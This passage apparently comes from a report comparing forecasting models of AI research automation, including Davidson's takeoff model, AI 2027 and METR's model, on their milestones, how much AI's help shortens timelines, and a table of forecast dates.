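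The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. Kwa describes his parameter values as educated guesses, and he says he can't usefully test the model on the past because AI automated so little research before 2025. Experts also disagree with each other about the choice to give labour a small role. In Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computation, and a model built on that estimate would give AI's help a larger effect late in automation.

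METR's automation curve diverges from Davidson's after AI can do half of tasks. In both models, going from 20% to 50% of tasks takes about 52 times as much effective compute, with METR's inputs at their midpoint. Reaching 100% then takes a further factor of about 190 in Davidson's model, while reaching just 99% takes almost 500,000 in METR's. The last tasks in METR's model are so difficult that automating them depends mostly on years of growth in computing power. Because the curves agree between 20% and 50%, evidence that AI already automates a fifth or a third of research can't settle which one is right.

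### Different finishing lines

The models forecast different milestones, so their dates can differ without contradicting each other. An Automated Coder could exist while people still choose every experiment. AI could do 99% of AI research while remaining poor at law, medicine or management. Davidson's full automation includes all of this work, and it also requires enough chips to run the AI copies that would replace everyone.

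The choice of milestone also affects how much time the feedback appears to save. In Davidson's model, most of the time saved by AI's help is saved late in automation. A forecast that stops when AI can do all the coding leaves out the later stage, in which AI improves its research taste and learns the rest of the economy's work. The 14 to 27 months saved in the corrected AI 2027 model may therefore be only part of the time its developers would expect the feedback to save before full automation.

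A useful comparison is the share of the wait that AI's help removes, counting from when each model appeared. These percentages were also calculated for this report. Davidson's two feedbacks together shorten the wait by 22% to 25%, and the research feedback alone shortens it by perhaps 17%. With its bug fixed, the AI 2027 model gives 25% with the benchmarks-and-gaps method and 35% with the time-horizons method, before the correction for diminishing returns. METR's model gives about 10%, or 16% with the largest weight on labour. By this measure, Davidson's research feedback is within the range of the later models, and most of the difference in years saved comes from the later models' shorter forecasts.

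In Davidson's model, many runs reach full automation by 2036 only with AI's help. The AI 2027 and METR models have shorter forecasts and reach their milestones before 2036 in the central case even without further help, so the feedback affects the probability of reaching them by 2036 mainly through the slower runs. Neither model gives a probability of full automation without feedback, because both stop at an earlier milestone.

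In the table, the dates for the AI 2027 model are the original ones, from before its developers fixed the bug.

| Model | Milestone | Date with feedback | Date without feedback | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, central forecast | All cognitive tasks | 2044 | 2050 or 2051 | Davidson; date without feedback calculated here |
| AI 2027, time horizons, steady trend | Superhuman coder | September 2028 | Summer 2031 | Developers' central run; date without feedback calculated here |
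| AI 2027, benchmarks and gaps | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | March 2031 | Lifland and Jurkovic; a reader's run of the code |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2031 | No figure | Developers' central run |
| Simplified uplift method, August 2026 | Automated Coder | May 2028 | Method can't separate it | Calculated here from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| GATE | AGI | 2034 | No figure | Model's median settings |
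| METR's simpler model, median | 99% of AI research | Mid or late 2032 | No figure | METR |
| METR's simpler model, midpoint inputs | 99% of AI research | Early 2033 | Late 2033 | Calculated here |
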